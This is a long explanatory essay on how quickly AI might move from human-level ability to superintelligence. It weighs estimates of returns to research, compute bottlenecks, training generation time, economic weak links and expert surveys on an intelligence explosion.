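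The estimate depends heavily on λ. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they helped each other more than they got in each other's way. Davidson and Houlden assume a speedup of only 1.23 times. With their figure and the same r, reaching ten times today's pace takes about six years instead of 17 months.

However, Chan and colleagues start at today's pace, which assumes that millions of new AI researchers would make no immediate difference. If progress instead immediately became eight times as fast, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, it would reach ten times today's pace after another two months, even with the lower figure for extra researchers. The timeline therefore depends heavily on the size of the first jump, which nobody can measure before AI research is fully automated.

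Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and they don't give a probability. Their paper is a warning, as the headline of Olson (2026), *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, indicates, but Olson also reports that they consider an explosion far from certain. For two of the three research areas, the plausible range for r includes values below 1. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips.

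Other gaps in the evidence could matter as much. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow the loop, and no data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate. Data could also run short in fields such as biology, where AI can't test its ideas as quickly as in programming.

Some sources of uncertainty could mean the estimate is too low. Most measurements of r leave out improvements made after the main phase of training, such as further training and better use of tools. Treating a smarter AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones may also undervalue it, since even a great many mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

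Finally, economists have mostly tested this kind of equation on growth of a few percent a year, but in Chan and colleagues' calculation, software improves more than sixfold in the first year at today's pace alone, and then much faster.

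## The view that the gap takes decades or is never crossed as a whole

The models in the last two sections represent the ability of AI, or the efficiency of its software, as a single quantity that research can keep raising. Some sceptics deny that any such quantity exists. Others accept that AI may become very capable but expect companies and institutions to take decades to make use of it. Economists add that some tasks would stay slow even if everything else sped up. Someone can accept one of these objections and reject the others.

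### A better mind in the same surroundings

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for building neural networks, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, a blog post about the essay, quotes his summary. Chollet holds that intelligence depends on the situation and that general intelligence does not exist. He describes a brain as one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He also argues that most human intelligence is in our civilization, and that our environment currently limits us more than our brains do.

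A gifted chemist with no laboratory, library or colleagues would discover very little, and making her twice as clever wouldn't help much. If Chollet is right, the same would be true of an AI. It might get better at thinking within a week, but the instruments, data and institutions it needs to produce results would still improve at their usual pace. There would also be no single ability in which AI could overtake humanity as a whole.

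Chollet also argues from history that, of the billions of human brains that have existed, none has designed an intelligence greater than itself (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018).

That record is about brains working alone. Millions of copies of a model doing AI research would be more like a scientific community than one brain, and groups of people have already built machines that beat everyone at chess and Go. A language model also starts with much of what people have written, so it doesn't have to build up a culture from nothing. Chollet's argument therefore counts more against Bostrom's scenario of one system outpacing the rest of the world than against automated research at a large company. Such a company already has most of the surroundings that AI research needs, though it might not have enough chips.

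Chollet also cites a mathematical result that if all possible problems were equally likely, no method of solving them would do better than any other on average. In that sense, he argues, no intelligence is general. *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum post replying to him, accepts the mathematics but points out that problems in our universe don't seem to be equally likely, and that an AI only has to outperform people on the problems that actually arise.

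The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the evidence for an intelligence explosion is weak. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, many of Bostrom's examples describe plausible ways for AI to improve rapidly but give no evidence that it will. Others, such as the suggestion that we could be one software insight away from an explosion, restate the conclusion. Thorstad also objects that the philosopher David Chalmers, who defended a version of Good's argument, treats intelligence and the ability to design AI as the same thing. A system could become much better at mathematics without becoming much better at choosing training data.

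This is a fair criticism of the older arguments. Forethought and Chan et al. have since tried to estimate the returns to research from data, though the data have serious gaps. Thorstad's objections are reasons to doubt that the interval would be short, but they don't show how long it would be.

### Invention, application and adoption

If a laboratory built an extremely capable model, people elsewhere would still have to find uses for it. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which it counts as normal technologies even though both transformed society. It distinguishes invention, in which researchers develop new methods, from innovation, in which companies build products with them, and diffusion, in which people adopt the products and adapt to them. Narayanan's slides on the essay give language models as an example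 of invention and an AI code editor as an example of innovation. Diffusion begins with individuals using AI to make simple apps.

These processes run at different speeds. A laboratory might need only months to train a model that reads X-rays as well as a radiologist. A company would then have to connect it to hospital records, regulators would have to approve it, and hospitals would have to decide who was responsible for its mistakes. Making the model ten times better wouldn't speed up approval by the same factor. A course page from Aalborg University summarises this view as one in which AI's effects unfold gradually over decades.

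Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that there is a gap to cross. *AI as Normal Technology* calls the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. In a follow-up, *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that no threshold of ability would trigger sudden effects.

Some evidence points to gradual change. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged how well AI did on over 6,000 text-based work tasks. AI improved steadily across many tasks at once, with little sign of "crashing waves", in which it suddenly masters a narrow group of tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, its success rate rose from roughly 60% in the spring of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

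But the same study makes it harder to believe that ability will take decades to arrive. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect AI to succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. They count minimally sufficient work as a success, and they chose tasks that language models could plausibly do, so this is far short of outdoing all of humanity. Still, if the forecast is roughly right, most of the delay in office work would have to come from slow adoption.

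An AI company can avoid much of that delay because it can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, without waiting for a finished product or outside buyers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports, citing OpenAI, that the share of the company's research computing power used to run models for internal coding grew 100-fold in the six months before July 2026. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. The figure measures how much OpenAI used the models, not how much they sped up its research, but it suggests that adoption inside a laboratory can take months.

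This is a good reply about AI research, but it doesn't apply to the rest of the economy. A laboratory could automate its research and produce AI better than the best specialists in many fields, while hospitals, builders and courts still used very little of it and people still did most of the world's work.

### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones attributes slow change to what he calls weak links, tasks that hold back everything that depends on them. Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer gives each of us 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix, a large table of numbers, very quickly, but Jones (2026) notes in an earlier version of the essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, that somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis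 to test.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up everything except ten days of human decisions. If AI does the other 90 days of work ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, which is about 5.3 times as fast. If AI does that work 100 times faster, the project takes 10.9 days, which is about 9.2 times as fast. Even if AI did it instantly, the ten days of decisions would remain, so by Amdahl's law the project can't go more than ten times as fast.

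That limit assumes that doing more of one task can never make up for doing less of another. Economists use a more general formula, which Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, write in this form:

Y = (Y₁^((σ − 1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ − 1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Y is total output, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the outputs of the tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one task can make up for another. If σ is 0.5, the formula reduces to 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …. A task with infinite output then adds nothing to the sum, so the slow tasks determine the total. The same is true for any σ below 1, so every task is essential.

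The limit can be much higher than tenfold, however. Suppose that all tasks are equally important at first, and that people move to the remaining tasks when AI takes over their old ones. If people still do a share s of the tasks, unlimited AI can multiply output by at most

(1/s)^(1/(1 − σ))

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Limit if people still do 10% of tasks | Limit if people still do 1% of tasks |
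|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1/2 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 2/3 | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

The bottom row matches the limit in Davidson's 2023 model, so he believes in weak links too. When people do a tenth of the work, his limit and the strict tenfold limit differ by a factor of 100. The value of σ is hard to determine in advance because past automation never left people with so few tasks.

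Jones and Tonetti studied the history of the US economy and found that machines had been improving at their tasks by at least three percentage points a year more than people had at theirs. Most productivity growth came from giving more tasks to these fast-improving machines. If businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in private-sector productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. The evidence about which tasks were automated, and when, is shaky because it came from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic".

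Jones and Tonetti then simulated the future in two ways. When AI continued the historical pattern of automation, economic growth reached only 2.5% a year by 2075. When the whole economy automated as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes became infinite in the equations, but not until around 2060. Growth sped up in both simulations because automation produced new ideas and those ideas led to more automation, but it exploded only when machines took over the last weak links. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary.

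Other economists expect even less in the near term. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that puts the figure at 0.7.

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post, replies that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. It forecasts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The economy would double in under three years at 30% and in just under six at 13%. Bayesian Investor accepts that weak links will remain after 2030 but expects most of them to be shortages of things like energy, not human labour. People might still care for dementia patients, for instance, but a company could expand without that work. This is one blogger's forecast, but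 whether growth depends on the tasks left to people is a real question about Jones's argument.

A more basic problem is that Jones and Tonetti measure from today, while a takeoff in Bostrom's sense starts once AI reaches human level. Much of the wait until 2060 in their faster simulation is the time machines need to take over the remaining tasks. By the time AI reaches human level, many weak links in mental work would be gone, but physical work, slow experiments and decisions that people wanted to keep for themselves would remain. Weak links are therefore a better reason to expect human-level AI to arrive late than to expect a long gap after it.

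Choosing what to test has looked like one of the AI research tasks most likely to stay with people. *TasteVal* (2026), published in October, compared AI systems with human experts at this skill, measuring the value of better choices as a multiple of computing power. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the expert baseline with a multiplier of 2.3, though the margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The models' scores had doubled every three months since December 2025.

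If those scores carry over to research at leading companies and the trend continues, the AI Futures Model's probability that better research taste alone could sustain an explosion rises from 51% to 88%. It is far from certain that they will carry over, because *TasteVal* by design uses tasks with quick feedback and easily checked answers, which the hardest choices in research seldom offer. But the AI being tested cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts, so it might have done better with an equal budget.

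In other sciences, people still do much of the work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages about science, and the scientists followed up on about a third of the AI's answers. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But if AI helps mainly with reading and writing papers, experiments could still limit the pace. The authors worked for or with OpenAI, and usage records show only what scientists ask AI to do, which may be less than it can do.

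Jones argues that AI could be dangerous even if growth is slow. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering would leave many weak links in the economy, but somebody could still use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Damaging a single essential link can do great harm, even though growth requires improving nearly all of them.

The main statements of these three cases are Chollet's 2017 essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), and Jones and Tonetti's figures (from a version dated March 2026). None of them covers Chan and colleagues' paper, Anthropic's September 2026 figures on its research agents, or *TasteVal*.

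### What larger groups expect

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) is the most useful survey on this interval. In October 2023, it gathered answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, a response rate of 15%. Each question went to only some of them. Two questions asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would someday exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then estimated the chance of a further change within two years and within 30 years of that point.

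| Change after high-level machine intelligence | Responses | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pace of global technological improvement rises dramatically, for example tenfold | 298 | 20% | 80% |
| Machine intelligence becomes "vastly better than humans at all professions" | 282 | 10% | 60% |

The typical respondent therefore thought a two-year interval unlikely, but also gave a 40% chance that machines would still not be vastly better than people after 30 years. These answers are closer to the slow view than to any of the models in the last two sections. But the interval starts later than Bostrom's, when machines already beat people at every task, including physical ones. Its endpoint also differs, since machines that were vastly cheaper than people without being better would also count.

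A third question was about the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in less than five years. Of 299 respondents, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely.

AI Impacts released the next round in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the researchers collected the answers in December 2024 and analysed 1,580 of them. The report covers views on arrival dates and risks but gives no medians for the interval. Respondents gave even odds of machines doing every task by 2042, but gave the same odds of machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2098. The two questions sound almost the same, so the wording matters a lot, and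 small differences between survey answers about the interval deserve little weight. The sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

METR (2025) asked a narrower question of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. It asked how likely AI progress would be to more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. At that rate, each year would bring as much improvement as the three years up to GPT-5. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the forecasters gave an 8% to 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. They may have partly doubted that AI would match top researchers in time, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean they expected a slow takeoff afterwards.

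The forecasting platform Metaculus has a question on the time from "weak" AGI to superintelligence. To count as weak AGI, a system only has to pass a short list of tests, such as a school-leaving exam and a video game, so the forecasts include any further time AI takes to reach human level in most kinds of work.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies and universities, who disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion was possible at all. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 researchers, in which 22.3% thought that AGI already existed and 5.9% thought that superintelligence did. At least 16% of respondents therefore believed that the interval between AGI and superintelligence was already under way.

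Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that 69.6% of the researchers thought superintelligence would require a breakthrough, compared with just over half for AGI. If they are right, AI could reach human level with better versions of today's methods and then stay there until somebody found the missing idea. Models that extend current trends can't predict how long that would take.

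## Whether self-improvement sustains itself: returns to research and computing power

When AI takes over AI research, the extra labour gives progress a one-time boost. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI's ability to find improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding them. In Forethought's models, this requires the returns to research, r, to exceed 1. Researchers disagree about how quickly improvements get harder to find and about how much a larger workforce can do without more chips for its experiments.

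### Estimates from past research

To estimate r, researchers choose a field in which somebody has recorded the efficiency of the best programs over the years, and compare its growth with the growth in research effort. Forethought used data from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and took the number of human researchers in each field as a rough measure of effort. If both quantities grow steadily,

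r = ln(yearly growth factor of efficiency) / ln(yearly growth factor of effort)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If efficiency triples every year while effort doubles, r is 1.10/0.69, or about 1.6.

Chan and colleagues report that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data of this kind to obtain central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an article for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, Ho and Whitfill say they don't think the existing data settle the question. Forethought based its own range, 0.5 to 2 after adjustment, on similar evidence.

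The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude from their own model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion. Most people who expect an explosion would agree, because ideas get harder to find even when r is above 1. Whether self-improvement sustains itself depends on how much harder they get to find.

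For language models, the answer depends heavily on the growth rates used in the formula. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, lists several published estimates of efficiency growth, and estimates that the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. Combining these estimates gives the following values of r.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | r if research effort doubles each year | r if research effort triples each year |
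|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (main training phase, small models) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times (main training phase, largest models) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 times (main training phase, another estimate) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times (all software improvements) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 times (all software improvements) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The top three rows probably understate r, because they compare progress in one phase of training with the growth of the entire staff. But headcount may be a poor measure of the effort behind a company's progress, because it leaves out people elsewhere whose published ideas the company uses and includes staff who do no research. The data are too rough to rule out an r well below 1 or well above 2.

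### Researchers and chips grew together

Even with perfect records of past progress, we couldn't separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of more chips, because both grew at the same time. The number of researchers grew two- or threefold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year.

A simple formula makes the difficulty clear. Let research effort be

effort = labour^a × experiment compute^(1 − a)

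where a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much labour matters. If labour and compute both triple every year, effort triples too, whatever the value of a. Data from such a period therefore fit every value of a equally well. After automation, though, labour could grow enormously while the stock of chips hardly changed. Doubling labour alone would then multiply effort by 2^a, and the return that matters for a software explosion would be a × r instead of r.

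If r is 1.4, progress accelerates only if a is above 71%. Across Ho and Whitfill's range for r, the threshold falls from 83% when r is 1.2 to 53% when r is 1.9. Spending offers a clue to the actual value of a, because a company that divides its budget sensibly will spend on each input in proportion to its contribution. Cunningham and his co-authors cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models. If a is a third, r would have to be above 3 for progress to accelerate.

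However, better software can also let the same chips run more experiments. If researchers find a method that halves the computation an experiment needs, they can run twice as many, and both inputs grow again. The low value of a then matters much less. This depends on whether researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same size while the models they are trying to improve get larger.

### A condition for self-sustaining acceleration

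*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a test that applies before full automation. Cunningham and his co-authors define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute. They follow one turn of the loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. An elasticity measures the strength of each step, meaning the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if

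(return to research) × (elasticity of research effort to capability) × (elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

The return to research, r, counts chips as part of research effort. Cunningham and his co-authors set r at 1 because they estimate that efficiency and effort both tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Across existing models, each doubling of training compute goes with a rise of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. This makes the last factor 6.5 in the formula's units. For self-improvement to sustain itself, the middle factor must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%.

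That rise of 15% per point compounds to a doubling over 4.5 points. In other words, when r is 1, software that is twice as good must lead to at least twice as much research.

Recent productivity gains from AI have been too small for self-improvement to sustain itself. Studies found no clear gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The company's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and its engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only 48%.

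Both sides of this comparison are uncertain. The fourfold figure comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and his co-authors think it is very likely too high. But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If productivity went from two to four times its original level over the last four points alone, the gain was 17% a point, above the threshold. The return to research matters just as much. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate in the table, r is 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%, so even the long-run average gain of 9% would exceed it.

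In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. METR also says that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming and that a long, rapid acceleration is still possible. Chan and colleagues cite the paper to support their view that the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

It may also be hard to notice when a system crosses the threshold into self-sustaining improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the number of people each infected person goes on to infect. This number measures the strength of the feedback against the rate at which further progress gets harder. In this model, making researchers more productive by other means speeds up progress without changing whether the loop amplifies itself, so rapid progress doesn't prove that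 an explosion is under way. A loop can also begin to amplify itself before progress visibly accelerates, much as an epidemic can grow while there are still few cases.

### Naam's estimate of the shortfall

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. By METR's figures, 15% against 9%, the shortfall is less than twofold. A reconstruction from METR's inputs, which may not follow Naam's own steps, shows how easy it is to get from one answer to the other.

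Cunningham and his co-authors point out that a gain in staff productivity overstates the gain in research, because labour is only part of what research needs. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, making the staff four times as productive raises effort by only 59%. The survey figure may also be too high. In a wider METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The table shows how many times stronger the loop would have to be in each case, with the return to research kept at 1.

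| Gain in staff productivity over 16 points | Shortfall if research effort is all labour | Shortfall if labour is a third of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 2 times | 3.6 | 11 |
| 1.4 times | 7.3 | 22 |

A shortfall of 5 to 10 is therefore a reasonable reading of the same evidence. It is arguably better than the headline comparison, which uses the most favorable survey figure and ignores the share of chips. But this estimate describes the average state of the loop between early 2025 and mid-2026, when people were still doing much of the research.

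Full automation would make the loop stronger. Each doubling of software efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If labour were the whole of research effort, effort would double as well, which is just enough for the loop to sustain itself when r is 1. If labour were a third of it, effort would rise by 26%, and the loop would be a third as strong as it needed to be. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam's sequel to the first post, replies that diminishing returns don't disappear when AI does all the research. That is true, but r already accounts for them. Naam's figure is good evidence that no explosion was under way in 2026 and much weaker evidence about what would happen after automation.

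### How soon AI researchers run out of ideas

METR has directly tested how fast returns diminish when AI searches for improvements. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and also had an AI model estimate the work behind each step. By both estimates, each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work and cost roughly $2,500. Most of that time went into ideas that failed.

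METR then had six AI models work separately on an already highly optimised version of the program, each with up to $10,000 to spend. People would have made the program about 4% faster for that money. The AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while extra spending on people kept producing gains.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks the apples it can reach, and then more hours of picking add little. If this is right, a company can't make up for a model's limits by running it for longer and needs a more capable one instead.

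The agents' curve comes from a single run on one small program, and METR calls its estimate of human costs very uncertain. The plateau is also weak evidence of where a better model would stop. For the loop to continue, each model only has to find enough improvements to produce a successor that can find more.

Naam argues that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but helps much less with the hardest ones, where the gains soon shrink and may stop altogether. This is a reason to be careful with all the historical estimates of r, which come from human researchers. If doubling the number of AI copies helps less than doubling the number of people, an r of 1.4 for humans could be below 1 for AI. Improvements that make each copy smarter would have the opposite effect.

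### What extra researchers can do without extra chips

The formula with the exponent a assumes a fixed degree of flexibility between researchers and chips. Jones and Tonetti's formula for the economy allows for any elasticity of substitution, σ. Applied to research labour L and experiment compute E with equal weights, it gives research output R as

R = (½L^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½E^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

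Suppose automation multiplies labour by 1,000 while the chips stay the same, so that L is 1,000 and E is 1. If σ is 0.8, the inner exponent is −0.25. Labour's term is then 1,000^(−0.25), or 0.178, and the average of 0.178 and 1 is 0.589. Raising that to the power of −4 gives 8.3, so a thousand times as much labour yields about eight times as much research.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research output with 1,000 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
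|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 32 times | None |
| 1.5 | 166 times | None |

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the earlier one with *a* = ½. If labour has a weight of a third instead of a half, the results for σ of 0.5, 0.8 and 1 fall to 1.5, 3.6 and 10 respectively.

When σ is below 1, each doubling of labour helps less than the one before. At 0.8, the first doubling raises output by 39%, but going from 1,000 to 2,000 times the original labour raises it by only 10%. An acceleration could therefore begin while AI labour is scarce and stop once that labour is plentiful. A company would get a burst of progress, perhaps a large one, and then have to wait for more chips.

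The answer depends on σ, which measures how easily computing power can replace researchers, and the best-known attempt to estimate it produced two conflicting results. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied how AI companies responded as the price of computing changed relative to researchers' pay. If chips can easily replace people, a company should buy many more chips per researcher when chips get cheaper. When they simply counted the computing power available, chips and researchers looked like good substitutes. When they accounted for the growing size of the leading models, the two looked like complements, each of little use without the other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which both co-authored, describes the findings as inconclusive.

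The two calculations disagree because they define the size of an experiment differently. The stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and the computation used in the largest training runs four- to fivefold. A company whose chips grew at the average rate could therefore run 3.3 times as many experiments of a fixed size each year, but only about three quarters as many if each experiment had to be a fixed fraction of the largest training run. By the fixed-size measure, experiments became cheaper and companies bought far more of them, whereas by the fixed-fraction measure, experiments became more expensive and companies kept paying for them, as one would expect if they couldn't do without them.

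So researchers can't use the data to settle the dispute until they know how large an experiment must be to be useful. Chan and colleagues conclude that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they consider it unclear whether experiments must. Some methods have strengths or flaws that appear only at full scale. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI could discover better ways to do this.

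Cunningham and his co-authors suggest two ways companies could find out how much computing power constrains research. A company could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive, though using AI labour in place of people would cut the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with twice both. If doubling both would help only slightly more than doubling the researchers alone, computing power would not be much of a constraint.

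### The time it takes to train each model

A research team can find a better algorithm in a day, but training a new model that uses it may take months. Training runs can now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If each round of self-improvement included such a run, then however clever the researchers were, AI could advance only about four generations a year.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out how this delay changes the mathematics. The growth equation in models like Forethought's predicts infinite progress in a finite time whenever r is above 1. In that equation, AI improves itself continuously, whereas real models come one after another. Ord uses the term "generation time" for the time one turn of the loop takes.

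Suppose software has quality A and each generation adds A² to it, an extremely steep rate of improvement. If A starts at 1, it reaches infinity in the equivalent continuous equation after the length of one generation. When improvement happens in separate steps, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. It never becomes infinite, because a finite number of finite steps can't add up to infinity. Ord proves that A can become infinite at some date only if generations shrink fast enough for an endless series of them to fit into a finite period, and A grows without limit. Generations of 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on shrink too slowly, because their total length has no limit.

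An older example, from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, does meet both conditions. AI takes two years to double the speed of computers, and since it runs on those computers, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. After four years, the speed is infinite. If every doubling must take at least one month, the first five still take a total of 46.5 months, but after that the speed doubles once a month and the growth rate stops rising.

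Ord concludes that growth faster than exponential but without an infinite endpoint is the normal case, and that this growth would probably end when developers could no longer shorten the loop. But nobody in this field seems to expect infinite growth, and AI could overtake humanity without it. In the example where each generation takes at least a month, speed still grows a thousandfold in the ten months after acceleration stops. If generations take three months, the steep series from 1 to 3.3 million takes 15 months. A fixed generation time rules out a takeoff of days, but allows one of a year or two if each generation improves enough on the last.

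Forethought responds to the objection by arguing that AI can also shorten the training runs. Eth and Davidson consider systems that make training a little faster in each generation, so that the next one arrives sooner. If software becomes four times as efficient, a company can train either a model with four times the effective compute in the same time or one with twice the effective compute in half the time.

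For example, suppose software becomes four times as efficient between training runs, the last run took 13 weeks, and research takes no time. If every run lasts 13 weeks, the fifth new model is the first to have more than a thousand times the original effective compute, and it is ready after 65 weeks. If the company instead halves the length of each run until it reaches a minimum of one week, the seventh new model passes that threshold after about 15 weeks. The shorter runs save almost a year but require more rounds of research.

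A company can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, by giving it further training or better tools. This avoids the wait, but nobody knows how much improvement it can produce. Accounting for retraining hardly changed the results of Davidson and Houlden's simulations. The need to retrain is therefore a good argument against the fastest takeoffs, but a weak one against a takeoff that lasts about a year.

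### Algorithms that only pay off at scale

A software explosion also assumes that better algorithms help when the training runs stay the same size. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues count against this, because the largest efficiency gains they identified came from methods whose advantage grows with computing power. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares two formulas. Models of a software explosion usually take capability to be

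C = A × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. An extreme version of scale dependence would be

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Let T be 100 and A be 50, so C is 5,000. Raising A to 100 doubles C to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 then adds nothing, because there isn't enough compute to make use of the better algorithms. But if the company later doubles T to 200, C jumps to 40,000. In such a world, automated researchers would pile up discoveries that brought little benefit until the company had built more data centres.

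The appendix also gives a reason why the past may be a poor guide. Companies have been expanding their training runs quickly, so they have looked for methods that work well at large scale. Researchers limited to a fixed supply of chips would look for other methods, as university laboratories already do to some extent. AI researchers might find many such methods.

Progress on small models suggests that such methods exist, though estimates of that progress differ widely. According to the same paper, algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a rate of 1.5-fold a year for small models, which would have given a factor of only 17. Byrnes attributes much of a similar saving to better data and cheaper hardware. If most of the gains came from better data, automated researchers would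 have to keep finding or producing better data for progress to continue.

### A loop that accelerates only some abilities

AI may speed up some parts of AI research and not others. Cunningham and his co-authors expect it to help most with tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making a program run faster. Some of these gains have low limits. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, engineers can at most double its speed. Other gains are limited by Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that haven't been improved limit how much faster the whole can go. The result would be what they call a growth spurt, which fades unless AI also learns to improve the remaining parts.

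The loop could also sustain itself without making AI much better at most other things, because it depends only on the abilities that help to improve algorithms. A company might then have systems that were far beyond any person at programming and mathematics but were progressing slowly at work where success is hard to check. Cunningham and his co-authors consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a general one. They add that a narrow system might discover a way for models to learn efficiently on the job, which could quickly spread the gains to other abilities.

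### When revenue pays for more chips

A software loop that is too weak to sustain acceleration by itself can still help do so in combination with other loops. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for chips and data that make AI more capable. Under METR's condition, acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of these loops add up to more than 1. With METR's figures of 9% a point and an r of 1, the software loop contributes about 0.56, so the loops that work through money would have to contribute more than about 0.44. METR has not yet estimated their contribution.

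Forethought thinks that progress is more likely than not to accelerate after full automation if AI improves only software, and it is more confident of this if AI also improves chip design. If AI can expand chip production too, Forethought considers an eventual acceleration very likely.

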